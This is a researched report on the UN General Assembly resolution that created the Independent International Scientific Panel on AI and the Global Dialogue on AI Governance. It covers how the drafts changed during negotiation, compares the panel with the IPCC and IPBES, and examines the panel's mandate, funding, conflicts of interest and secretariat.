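# Assessments of the UN AI panel resolution co-facilitated by Héctor Gómez Hernández

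## What did the resolution create, and how was it negotiated?

On 26 August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on artificial intelligence (AI). Ambassadors Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica led the negotiations. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts who summarize AI research for governments each year. People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), though not everyone accepts the comparison. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can make rules, and much of the argument about the resolution is over how much good they can do without that power.

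### Where the mandate came from

In September 2024 the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, recommended a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue. The advisory body wanted the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Member states took up both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to the Pact for the Future. In their first letter to delegations, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) quoted the states' commitments to establish a panel "to promote scientific understanding" and to initiate a dialogue in the margins of existing UN meetings. Those commitments don't mention working towards a framework, so the plan was already less ambitious when the two ambassadors called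 their first meeting.

Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, announced their appointment as co-facilitators on 8 November 2024. Co-facilitators are ambassadors who run a negotiation on behalf of all member states. They call the meetings, collect each delegation's views, write a draft and revise it until no delegation is willing to block it. Writing the draft gives them influence, because the other delegations end up arguing over their wording, but they cannot impose it. The co-facilitators circulated their first paper in February 2025 and described it in their covering letter, UN (2025), as a synthesis of the points on which delegations were already converging.

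### The terms

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), has twelve paragraphs. To select the panel, the Secretary-General publishes criteria and opens a call for candidates, who must disclose any conflicts of interest. He then recommends 40 people, weighing expertise, a mix of disciplines, geography and gender, and giving "due consideration" to member states' nominees. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Assembly then appoints the members for three years, in their personal capacity.

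That leaves it somewhat unclear who controls the selection, and governments interpreted it differently at the meeting. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *General Assembly* (2025), the British delegate insisted that the nationality cap creates no "country slots" and gives no delegation a part in designating members. Iran's delegate said selection must stay firmly under member states' authority. The text gives Iran less than it wanted, since states can nominate candidates but the Secretary-General draws up the list.

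Each year the panel produces one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it may inform a government's choice but not recommend one. The panel can also produce thematic briefs on subjects it picks. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, report to the Assembly in up to two discussions a year.

The Dialogue lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside an already scheduled UN event. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue. Two ambassadors chair each session, choose the main topics and write a summary. The agenda is broad, from safe and trustworthy systems to human rights, open-source models and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. Military AI is outside the scope of both bodies, and the secretariat has to work within existing resources. The Assembly may reconsider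 the whole arrangement when it reviews the Compact in 2027.

### How the text changed

Gómez and Chan issued an outline in February 2025, a first full text (the "zero draft") in March, and then a series of revisions (Rev 1, Rev 2 and so on). The drafts differed most on who would choose the experts and whether states would negotiate anything further on AI governance.

| Draft | Choosing the panel | Further agreement on AI governance |
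|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | None; the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary |
| Rev 1, 15 May | A 20-member committee appoints 40 experts; states elect half the committee, the Secretary-General names the rest | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Rev 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; Assembly appoints | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
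| Rev 3, 24 June | As Rev 2 without the word "closed"; at most two per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution |
| Rev 4, 17 July | At most two per affiliation; no mention of state nominations | A negotiated declaration |
| Final, 26 August | At most two per nationality or affiliation; state nominations return | "Common understandings" |

The right-hand column is the clearest case of states bargaining a commitment down. Under the third revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the President of the General Assembly would have appointed a new pair of co-facilitators to prepare a resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before the 2027 review. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society, describes this proposal as contentious. Three weeks later, the fourth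 revision replaced the resolution with a declaration that companies and civil-society groups could also endorse. In the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, hold "consultations" rather than negotiations, and the result has no named form. Governments still have to "agree" on something, which the United States opposed. Its delegate told the Assembly that the exercise was unnecessary.

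Rev 2 had asked only for a chapter, but Rev 3 contained a resolution, as well as much longer passages on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The timing suggests that these changes were a concession to the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported on 17 June that the bloc could not support Rev 2, and Rev 3 followed a week later. Other states then seem to have reversed most of the concession, although the capacity-building passages stayed. Iran's complaint at the adoption fits this reading. Its delegate said that the G77's main demands had been "largely disregarded", including a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years and a plenary body through which governments would deal with the panel.

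Rev 1 included a "Plenary on AI", which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes as a subsidiary of the Assembly that would have met twice a year, discussed the panel's work and elected half of the appointment committee. The second revision (Rev 2) of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* dropped both the plenary and the committee. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, had liked the appointment committee and called Rev 2 a "clear regression". Rev 2 also merely encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but Rev 3 made disclosure compulsory again, as it had been in the zero draft.

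The panel's own task also narrowed early in the negotiations. In the February outline, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel would scan the horizon, give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies and start its own research on capacity gaps. The zero draft kept some of this, with assessments of AI "capabilities" and work on biases in models. By Rev 2, the task was to synthesise and analyse existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts, and it stayed that way in the final text. Business groups had pushed in that direction. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the panel does no new research, and the CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, wanted the words "building on existing research". It is hard to tell whether their comments made the difference, because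 the panel was already meant to draw on existing initiatives under the Compact. The final text does not prevent the panel from using a thematic brief as an early warning, but does not require it to do so.

### Who deserves the credit

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), in *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, called Rev 4 the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before 1 p.m. the next day. The silence evidently did not hold, because a copy of the UN's document list in *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) shows a Rev 5 dated 1 August, and the adopted text differs from Rev 4 on exactly the points in the last two rows of the table.

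The UN library's entry for the draft *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 18 August, lists the President of the General Assembly as the submitter. Some commentary instead credits the United States with sponsoring the resolution, probably through confusion with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States led.

The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, which the UN counts as consensus but which means only that nobody asked for a vote. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, and the United States from its references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the process had been "tougher than expected" and the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text.

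Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), called the leadership of the two ambassadors, Gómez and Chan, key to the consensus, but a ministry can be expected to praise its own ambassador. Praise from other states carries a little more weight. The United States, China and Iran all thanked the pair, though such thanks are routine, and Russia noted their constructive role and their willingness to take states' positions into account. The drafts suggest that the two deserve more limited credit. Their texts included the two committees, the appointment committee, the Plenary on AI, the further resolution and the declaration, and none of these survived. They did produce a text that the United States, China, Russia and the European Union would all let through in the summer of 2025, with both bodies intact, but what each of these parties refused shaped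 the design at least as much as the ambassadors did.

The co-facilitators were more positive about the resolution. Speaking for both countries after the adoption, Costa Rica's delegate described the moment as a "historic juncture" and the two bodies as the first pillars of a new multilateral architecture for AI. She also called the text a carefully crafted balance between "levels of ambition", apparently acknowledging that it could have been stronger. Gómez had sounded more uneasy a few months earlier. "AI is going so fast," he told the magazine Envoy in *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, adding that there would still be "a long way to go" once the panel existed. He expected the experts to pinpoint vulnerabilities and the weaknesses of the multilateral system itself, which goes well beyond the summary of existing research that the panel has to produce.

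### The complaint about consultation

Yang had asked the co-facilitators to ensure the "meaningful engagement" of stakeholders, the UN's term for interested parties other than governments. Amaj Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist and founder of an AI company, thinks they fell well short. Rahimi-Midani (2025) wrote in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that civil society, academia and industry were invited twice in eight months of talks, for a couple of hours each time.

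The UN's official calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, supports the count. It lists twelve sessions with member states between January and June 2025 and two with stakeholders, on 18 February and 2 April. Both stakeholder sessions took place before Rev 1, so outside groups never had a scheduled session on any of the revisions in which the plenary, the nationality cap and the further resolution were added and removed. The UN's online form for written submissions was open only from 1 to 21 February, before there was a draft to comment on, though business and human rights groups still sent comments on the zero draft. Gómez described a more open process to Envoy, with virtual open rooms that "everybody who wanted to participate" could join, including Google and Microsoft. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless he was counting informal contacts or the much larger consultations on the Compact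 itself.

Some of Rahimi-Midani's other points are less well supported. He credits the US delegation with stressing the participation of women and girls, especially from the Global South. In the transcript, the US delegate mentions women's participation while objecting to the word "gender", and says nothing there about the Global South. He also reports that ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, warned of "symbolic inclusion". That phrase does not appear in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter it sent to the co-facilitators on 4 April with six other organisations and three individuals. The signatories objected to a "government-centric approach" to choosing the panel and to the lack of any structured role for civil society. They also feared that the elected advisers in the zero draft could "mediate or neutralise" the experts'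 findings.

The final text matches several of the letter's requests. It dropped the body of elected advisers and requires panel members to disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term. It also moved the first full Dialogue from New York to Geneva, which the signatories considered safer for activists from the Global South. Human rights, mentioned once in the zero draft, became a separate item on the Dialogue's agenda. The signatories did not get a defined role for the UN's human rights office or a guaranteed place for civil society. Little of this can be confidently attributed to the letter, since governments were asking for some of the same things, but the process was more responsive to outside views than its timetable suggests.

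ARTICLE 19's co-signatories did not want governments to use the Dialogue to negotiate outcomes on AI, and Global Partners Digital repeated the demand in June. The resolution largely met it, but a year later Global Partners Digital itself observed, in its guide *UN AI Governance*, that the co-chairs' summary of each Dialogue carries less political weight because nobody negotiates it. It is difficult for a two-day meeting to produce both an open discussion and a text that binds governments politically, and the resolution mostly provides for the discussion.

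### What followed

- **25 September 2025:** Member states launched the Dialogue in New York. The Secretary-General's call for panel candidates was open by then, as IISD reported in *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.
- **31 October 2025:** The President of the General Assembly announced the Dialogue's co-chairs in the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025). They came from El Salvador and Estonia.
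- **February 2026:** The Assembly appointed all 40 people on the Secretary-General's list, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United States had requested the vote and opposed the list together with Paraguay, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.
- **1 July 2026:** The panel published a preliminary report.
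- **6 and 7 July 2026:** The first Dialogue took place in Geneva.
- **21 September 2026:** The panel published its first thematic brief.
- **May 2027:** The second Dialogue is due in New York, according to a June 2026 notice from the UN (2026).

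## Is the panel an "IPCC for AI"?

The panel has the same basic job as the IPCC, but governments are far more involved in the IPCC. They help decide what the IPCC writes about and approve its main summaries line by line, whereas nobody outside the AI panel has to approve what it publishes.

### How the IPCC works

An IPCC assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where experts outline the report. The 195 member governments then approve the outline, and some try to keep awkward subjects out of it. Even the term "fossil fuel" has met with opposition.

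Next, experts write the drafts, largely on their own. According to Hicks and Ward, 209 lead authors and 50 review editors worked on just one volume of the IPCC assessment published in 2013 and 2014. A United Nations University (UNU) brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, lists the IPCC as having 14 experts, which must be a mistake.

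Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and both experts and governments comment on the second. An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* allowed eight weeks for the expert review, with a minimum of six.

Finally, governments meet the authors to approve, line by line, the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers are most likely to read. They also "accept" the long chapters behind it as a fair account of the science, but without discussing each line. After that, authors can make only minor edits to the chapters and changes that keep them consistent with the summary (IPCC, 2024). Some of the wording that governments negotiate can therefore end up in the chapters.

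This process makes it hard for governments to dispute the findings later, because they have approved every line. Velasco and colleagues credit it with securing political support and describe IPCC assessments as the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement. But the process is slow. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that in late 2025 governments again failed to agree on when the current round of reports should appear. Many wanted the reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts before approving them. Both groups argued that their timetable would be fairer to developing countries.

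### How the panel compares

The closest relative of the IPCC is the biodiversity body IPBES (the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services), which dates from 2012.

| | IPCC | IPBES | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | A bureau that governments elect, mostly from government nominees | A 25-member expert panel that governments elect | The Secretary-General proposes 40; the General Assembly appoints them |
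| Who approves reports | Governments, line by line for the summary | Governments, line by line for the summary | The panel itself |
| Length of cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |
| Who writes the rules of procedure | Member governments | Member governments | The panel itself |

According to its guide to producing assessments, IPBES finishes an assessment much as the IPCC does, with governments approving the summary line by line and accepting the chapters. Yet an IPBES assessment takes about half as long, so this kind of approval doesn't have to mean a six-year wait. IPBES also treats Indigenous and local knowledge as evidence alongside published research.

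An older model is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly set up in 1955. Like the AI panel, it reports directly to the Assembly and has no power to regulate. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings when they set safety standards. But UNSCEAR consists of 31 member states, each of which nominates its own experts. Iran wanted something similar for the AI panel, insisting that selection stay under states' authority. UNSCEAR has kept its scientific reputation for about seventy years, so experts chosen by governments can still be credible. However, radiation is a much narrower subject than AI, and fewer companies have a financial stake in the findings.

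Velasco and colleagues conclude from these bodies that the AI panel should keep assessment separate from regulation, include social science and local knowledge, and find new ways to handle the volume of evidence. They also want it to learn from companies without being captured by them. This may be the hardest task, because most AI innovation happens inside companies, while the older panels dealt mainly with academic and public-sector science. The brief is favourable to the panel's design and calls the choice of independent experts "a good one", though its lead author, Lucia Velasco, runs AI policy at the UN's digital office.

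### How much influence should governments have?

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Tony Oweke argues that a body like this needs both legitimacy with governments and scientific credibility, and that these are in tension. Its legitimacy depends on responding to governments' priorities and taking account of conditions in countries like theirs, while its credibility requires rigorous methods and the freedom to report findings that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages the science's credibility, but governments with no involvement may ignore the results. He says the IPCC and IPBES manage this tension by having governments help set the questions and approve the summaries while experts keep control of the evidence. He admits that this takes years and that approval at the IPCC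 has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Oweke represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, so he took part in the dispute he describes. By his account, the bloc wanted more say over nominations and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. He says the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

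"Tenuous" seems too mild a word for a bloc whose main demands, according to Iran, included a plenary of governments. The plenary in Rev 1 would have had a role in appointing the experts. Iran itself called for state control of selection, which went further than anything Oweke attributes to the bloc.

The Global North got most of what it wanted here. At the adoption, Iraq's delegate said on behalf of the developing countries that they had shown "considerable flexibility", while the European Union said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025). States did gain slightly more influence over selection. Under the late June draft, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General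 was to consider nominations from member states "and other nominations". The final text mentions only those from member states. The change may not have mattered much, since anyone could still answer the open call.

Oweke also complains that the resolution doesn't say how the panel should make decisions, review drafts or settle disagreements. He writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague text out of "political expediency". At the IPCC, governments adopted rules on preparing and reviewing reports in 1999 and amended them at seven sessions between 2003 and 2013 (IPCC, 2013). Oweke expects the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write such rules from scratch, for experts who meet mostly online and are mostly unfamiliar with UN politics.

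He sees some advantage in this, because the panel is free to decide how it works and what its reports look like. But he thinks its choices before the first full annual report, due in 2027, will determine whether governments treat it as an authority. To be legitimate, it has to set its procedures openly and independently, and represent a range of perspectives in its reports. Its credibility depends on rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. He is right that these are the urgent gaps, and the panel can fill most of them without giving governments any control over its findings.

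### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025), a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed giving governments a good deal of control over the panel. The General Assembly would elect an advisory council of 40 states for three-year terms, much as the IAEA has a 35-state board. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to government or industry. Those experts would write the annual report, drawing on four working groups, and send it to the council.

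Any state on the council could then add a footnote recording its dissent. The council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority for each amendment, or 27 votes if all 40 states took part. Morse and colleagues argued that governments would be more likely to publicise and use a report they had endorsed. They preferred voting to the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report leaves little time for long negotiations.

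The two-thirds rule would have stopped a single government from holding up the report, but 14 states could still have blocked it, because the council also had to approve the final report by two-thirds. The rule would also have let 27 states rewrite a scientific finding over the objections of the experts who wrote it. The plan's footnotes are better than its voting rule because they would let governments disagree publicly without changing the experts' conclusions.

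The text that the UN General Assembly adopted does not provide for a council, a vote on the report, or amendments or footnotes by governments. It also has no formal outside review, though the panel may consult outside experts informally. The AI Policy Lab (2025), a research group at Umeå University in Sweden, had suggested a scientific advisory board to provide oversight and peer review.

Governments can still put pressure on the panel in other ways. At a briefing on 19 June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the European Union listed subjects it wanted the panel to cover in thematic briefs. India asked for equal attention to the benefits of AI. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs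 the panel, replied that it makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. These requests don't bind the panel, but its members know that the same governments can decide in 2027 whether it continues.

### The rules the panel made for itself

By the time of that briefing, the panel had divided itself into seven working groups, and members had ranked the ones they wanted to join. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. After meeting in person in Madrid in April, members added a small editorial group for urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group.

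They also had to decide what to do if one member rejected a conclusion outright. They agreed that each member reads the whole report at the end and either signs off or doesn't. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but wouldn't stop publication, though nobody refused.

So neither a government nor a single expert can veto the report, but the panel's members still face pressure to compromise. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and other co-chair, told governments that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". She described the preliminary report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". On her account, a panel of independent experts can by itself produce some of the caution that people often blame governments for in IPCC summaries.

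It is harder to tell how much agreement a statement needed to get into the report. Bengio spoke of a "sufficient majority" without giving a number. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for presenting a smooth consensus without explaining how it was reached. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority views and its level of confidence in each finding. They also say it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's. That worry seems misplaced, because the resolution has no approval stage and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Their point about consensus is stronger, because a reader cannot tell which findings all 40 members accepted and which several doubted.

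The United Kingdom had raised the same problem before the panel began work. When the Assembly appointed the members in February, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those rules, the UN reported. In June the United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered during the meeting. The UK government set a precedent by publishing procedures, including a section on managing disputes, for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs.

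### Is a yearly report worth the cost?

The best argument for the panel's design is speed. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Task length here roughly means how long the work would take a person. If that pace continued, this is how much would change between one report and the next:

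| Report cycle | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| One year (AI panel) | About 2 to 3 | 3 to 8 times |
| Three years (IPBES) | 5 to 9 | 35 to 500 times |
| Six years (IPCC) | 10 to 18 | 1,200 to 260,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last six years, so the six-year figures are not a forecast. But even at the slower rate, an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that had long been obsolete, and three years would probably be too long as well.

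Faster reports get less review, and these numbers illustrate that trade-off but don't resolve it. The panel published its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment, and Ressa said members had "roughly a month to argue this all out". Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a mechanism for consulting outside experts, which suggests it didn't yet have a formal one.

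Some of that review could be restored without much delay. Eight weeks of expert comments, the IPCC's old norm, would take less than a sixth of a year. On the trend above, the tasks that AI can complete would lengthen by about 20 to 40 per cent in that time. That delay seems reasonable if it lets outside scientists check the annual report, though perhaps not for a short brief on an urgent subject.

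Government approval is harder to fit in, but without it states may not feel bound by the findings. As a warning, Velasco and colleagues cite an international agricultural assessment that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result, which Velasco and colleagues consider rigorous. Governments could dismiss an AI report at least as easily if none of them had endorsed it.

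However, line-by-line approval probably would not help the panel now. The IPCC's method depends on consensus, and the United States voted against appointing the panel. Under IPCC rules, US delegates could have delayed the first report by objecting to individual sentences.

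## Are the panel's mandate, money and independence sufficient?

The mandate is narrow, but the panel can do useful work within it. Its funding and safeguards against conflicts of interest are harder to defend, partly because the UN has published little about them.

### Two early verdicts

Two think tanks judged the resolution before the panel had any members. In September 2025, Chatham House called the new bodies "mostly powerless" in *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), but thought they could still shape the global AI agenda and create non-binding norms that matter. A month later, *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute in Washington, concluded that "the jury is out" on their influence.

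The Chatham House and AEI assessments both expected slow institutions, uncertain funding and no means of enforcement, but concluded that imperfect cooperation was better than none. The AEI article repeats several of Chatham House's phrases, including "symbolic triumph", so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chatham House and AEI differ over what the bodies are for. Chatham House treats their inclusiveness as the main achievement. AEI asks whether the aim is to get the best research on AI safety or to spread the benefits of AI in line with the UN's development goals, and thinks it naive to expect one set of rules to do both. That objection only partly applies, because the panel does no new research and makes no rules. But the panel's first report covered seven fields, from agriculture to child safety, and such a broad remit leaves less time for each subject.

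The doubts about speed have proved the least accurate. The panel published a report within four months of its first meeting, and in September 2026 it published a brief on an incident from that summer. AEI had been thinking of bodies whose members represent states, but the panel's members don't.

### Only existing research, and no recommendations

The panel can only summarise existing research, and research on AI goes out of date quickly. At a UN press briefing on 1 July 2026, Bengio said studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, during which AI keeps improving. The panel's findings on jobs therefore describe the effects of older systems.

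A mandate for original research would not help the panel much without access to the AI systems. Ressa told the same briefing that developers can watch how their models behave in the real world, while everyone else sees only what the developers choose to share. The resolution gives the panel no right to demand more information. Such a mandate might still have let the panel commission work on the gaps it finds, such as how much AI raises the risk of an intentionally created pandemic.

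The rule against recommendations frustrated some reporters. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from AFP, said that the IPCC had also started by explaining the science and that this approach hadn't worked.

Bengio repeated what he had told governments in June, that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. In his view, mixing preferences with facts distorts the facts, and he gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Ressa added that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it makes no recommendations. This is a good reason for the panel to be cautious, since the United States opposed its appointment.

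Ressa said that the prescribing would happen at the Dialogue, but the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and it ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Its closest thing to a prescription is the "common understandings" that governments are supposed to reach in 2027.

The rule is also less strict in practice than it sounds, and a government looking for advice can find some in the United Nations report of July 2026. The report calls a UN platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Ressa told reporters that the report's strongest "directional claim" was about shifting governance from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it.

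### Military AI

Chatham House said that leaving out military AI raises questions about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Much advanced AI is dual-use. A model that finds security flaws for a company to fix could find the same flaws for an army, and a model that helps biologists design vaccines might also help a weapons programme.

In its July report, the panel puts the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". It does cover such misuse by non-state actors, and reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. The mandate therefore covers a terrorist group's use of an AI model, but presumably not a state weapons programme's use of the same model.

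Chatham House itself gives the best defence of excluding military AI from the panel's mandate, which is that the subject was already too politicised for progress among all states. Including it could easily have prevented consensus on the resolution. The panel can still describe what a model is able to do, since that doesn't depend on who uses it. But it has to leave out how armed forces use such models, which is a serious omission in a report on the risks of AI.

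### No power to enforce

AEI points out that the UN cannot enforce its decisions on AI, and that they would mean little if a major AI power such as the United States or China refused to comply. Chatham House agrees with the critics about enforcement.

The panel's inability to enforce its findings is the least serious of its limits. The IPCC doesn't enforce its findings either, and UNSCEAR, the radiation committee, relies on other agencies to act on its work. But the AI panel has no equivalent partner, since the Dialogue sets no standards.

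### Who pays?

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", so neither got a budget of its own. It also encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Panel members are unpaid, and AEI worried that experts from developing countries, whose employers are often short of money, would find it hard to take part.

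The UN's existing resources were under strain. At the July briefing, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that UN rules had forced the organization to return "unspent" money it had never received because member states hadn't paid their dues. The day before, states had agreed to suspend that practice on a trial basis.

The panel came to depend on donors. In its United Nations report, it thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay, and says it could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Spain had co-facilitated the resolution through Gómez and then helped pay for the panel. This gives Spain a stake in the panel's success, though there is nothing improper about a country funding a project it campaigned for.

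The UN has not published a budget for the panel or the amounts its four donors gave, so readers can't tell whether they gave similar sums or one of them paid for nearly everything. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who criticised the panel's account of its consensus, add that the report doesn't separate money from in-kind help or state any conditions. This level of disclosure arguably falls short of the resolution, which calls for contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency".

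### Ties to companies

Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big US technology firms. The panel's own list, *Panel Members*, supports his count. It shows one member each from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, although the Salesforce member is also a professor at Stanford.

A broader definition also includes Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank behind the GigaChat models, and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. It would include Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud but has run a research laboratory since 2023. The list shows nobody employed by OpenAI or Anthropic.

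The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed a stricter rule. It would have barred anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the main expert committee, but allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The panel could then have used their knowledge without giving them a say over the final report. That knowledge is useful because the private sector produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to figures Ressa gave reporters. Even on the broader definition, six or seven members out of 40 are too few to control the panel.

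Some ties are less direct. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel was close to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article appeared four days after the panel's brief on an incident involving OpenAI.

Members have to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't say that the public gets to see the disclosures. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise covers orders, but a member could keep it and still own shares in an AI company. Tucker and colleagues compare the practice of three other bodies:

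| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each form goes into a searchable public database |
| World Health Organization | The public can see members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Declarations stay confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| AI panel | Declarations are compulsory but unpublished, with no known review committee |

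The panel most closely resembles the IPCC, without the committee. The medicines agency is the better example to follow because it judges particular companies' products. The panel has started to do something similar. Its July report has a box on Anthropic's Mythos model, and its September brief is about OpenAI's agents.

### Who runs the secretariat?

Chatham House says the panel's secretariat is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), and Tucker and colleagues also place it there. But Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on the whole UN system instead. The resolution doesn't mention ODET.

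The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate a secretariat that also includes members from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

The staff list in the July report has 21 people, but it doesn't show how many work full-time for the panel. Nine of them, including Gill, are from ODET and handle all the coordination, fundraising and communications. The other twelve come from six other parts of the UN and work as rapporteurs or help with drafting. ODET therefore runs the secretariat. ECNL (2025), a civil-society organisation, had wanted ODET to run it, but with an advisory council that included a representative of the UN's human rights office. The resolution created no such council.

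According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, because its agencies compete for mandates and donations and may give self-serving advice. The actual arrangement also lets the secretariat give "substantive support" if the panel asks. As a safeguard, the three people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Money is again the weak point, because ODET raises funds for the panel while having its own AI policy mandate.

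### The Umeå researchers' remedies

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. Their complaint is that the panel expects the public to trust it as a group of scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency. They find the funding especially awkward for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power, since its donors are three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They propose five remedies:

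1. Publish how the panel assesses evidence, chooses priorities and settles disagreements.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and responses to expert feedback.
3. Set out competing views where members disagree, and say how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and create a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside.
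5. Pool donations so that no government's money is tied to a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The fourth is the most urgent, and the UN could start on it quickly because it already has the declarations. The first should be uncontroversial. A week before the panel was appointed, diplomats and experts at a meeting described in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making.

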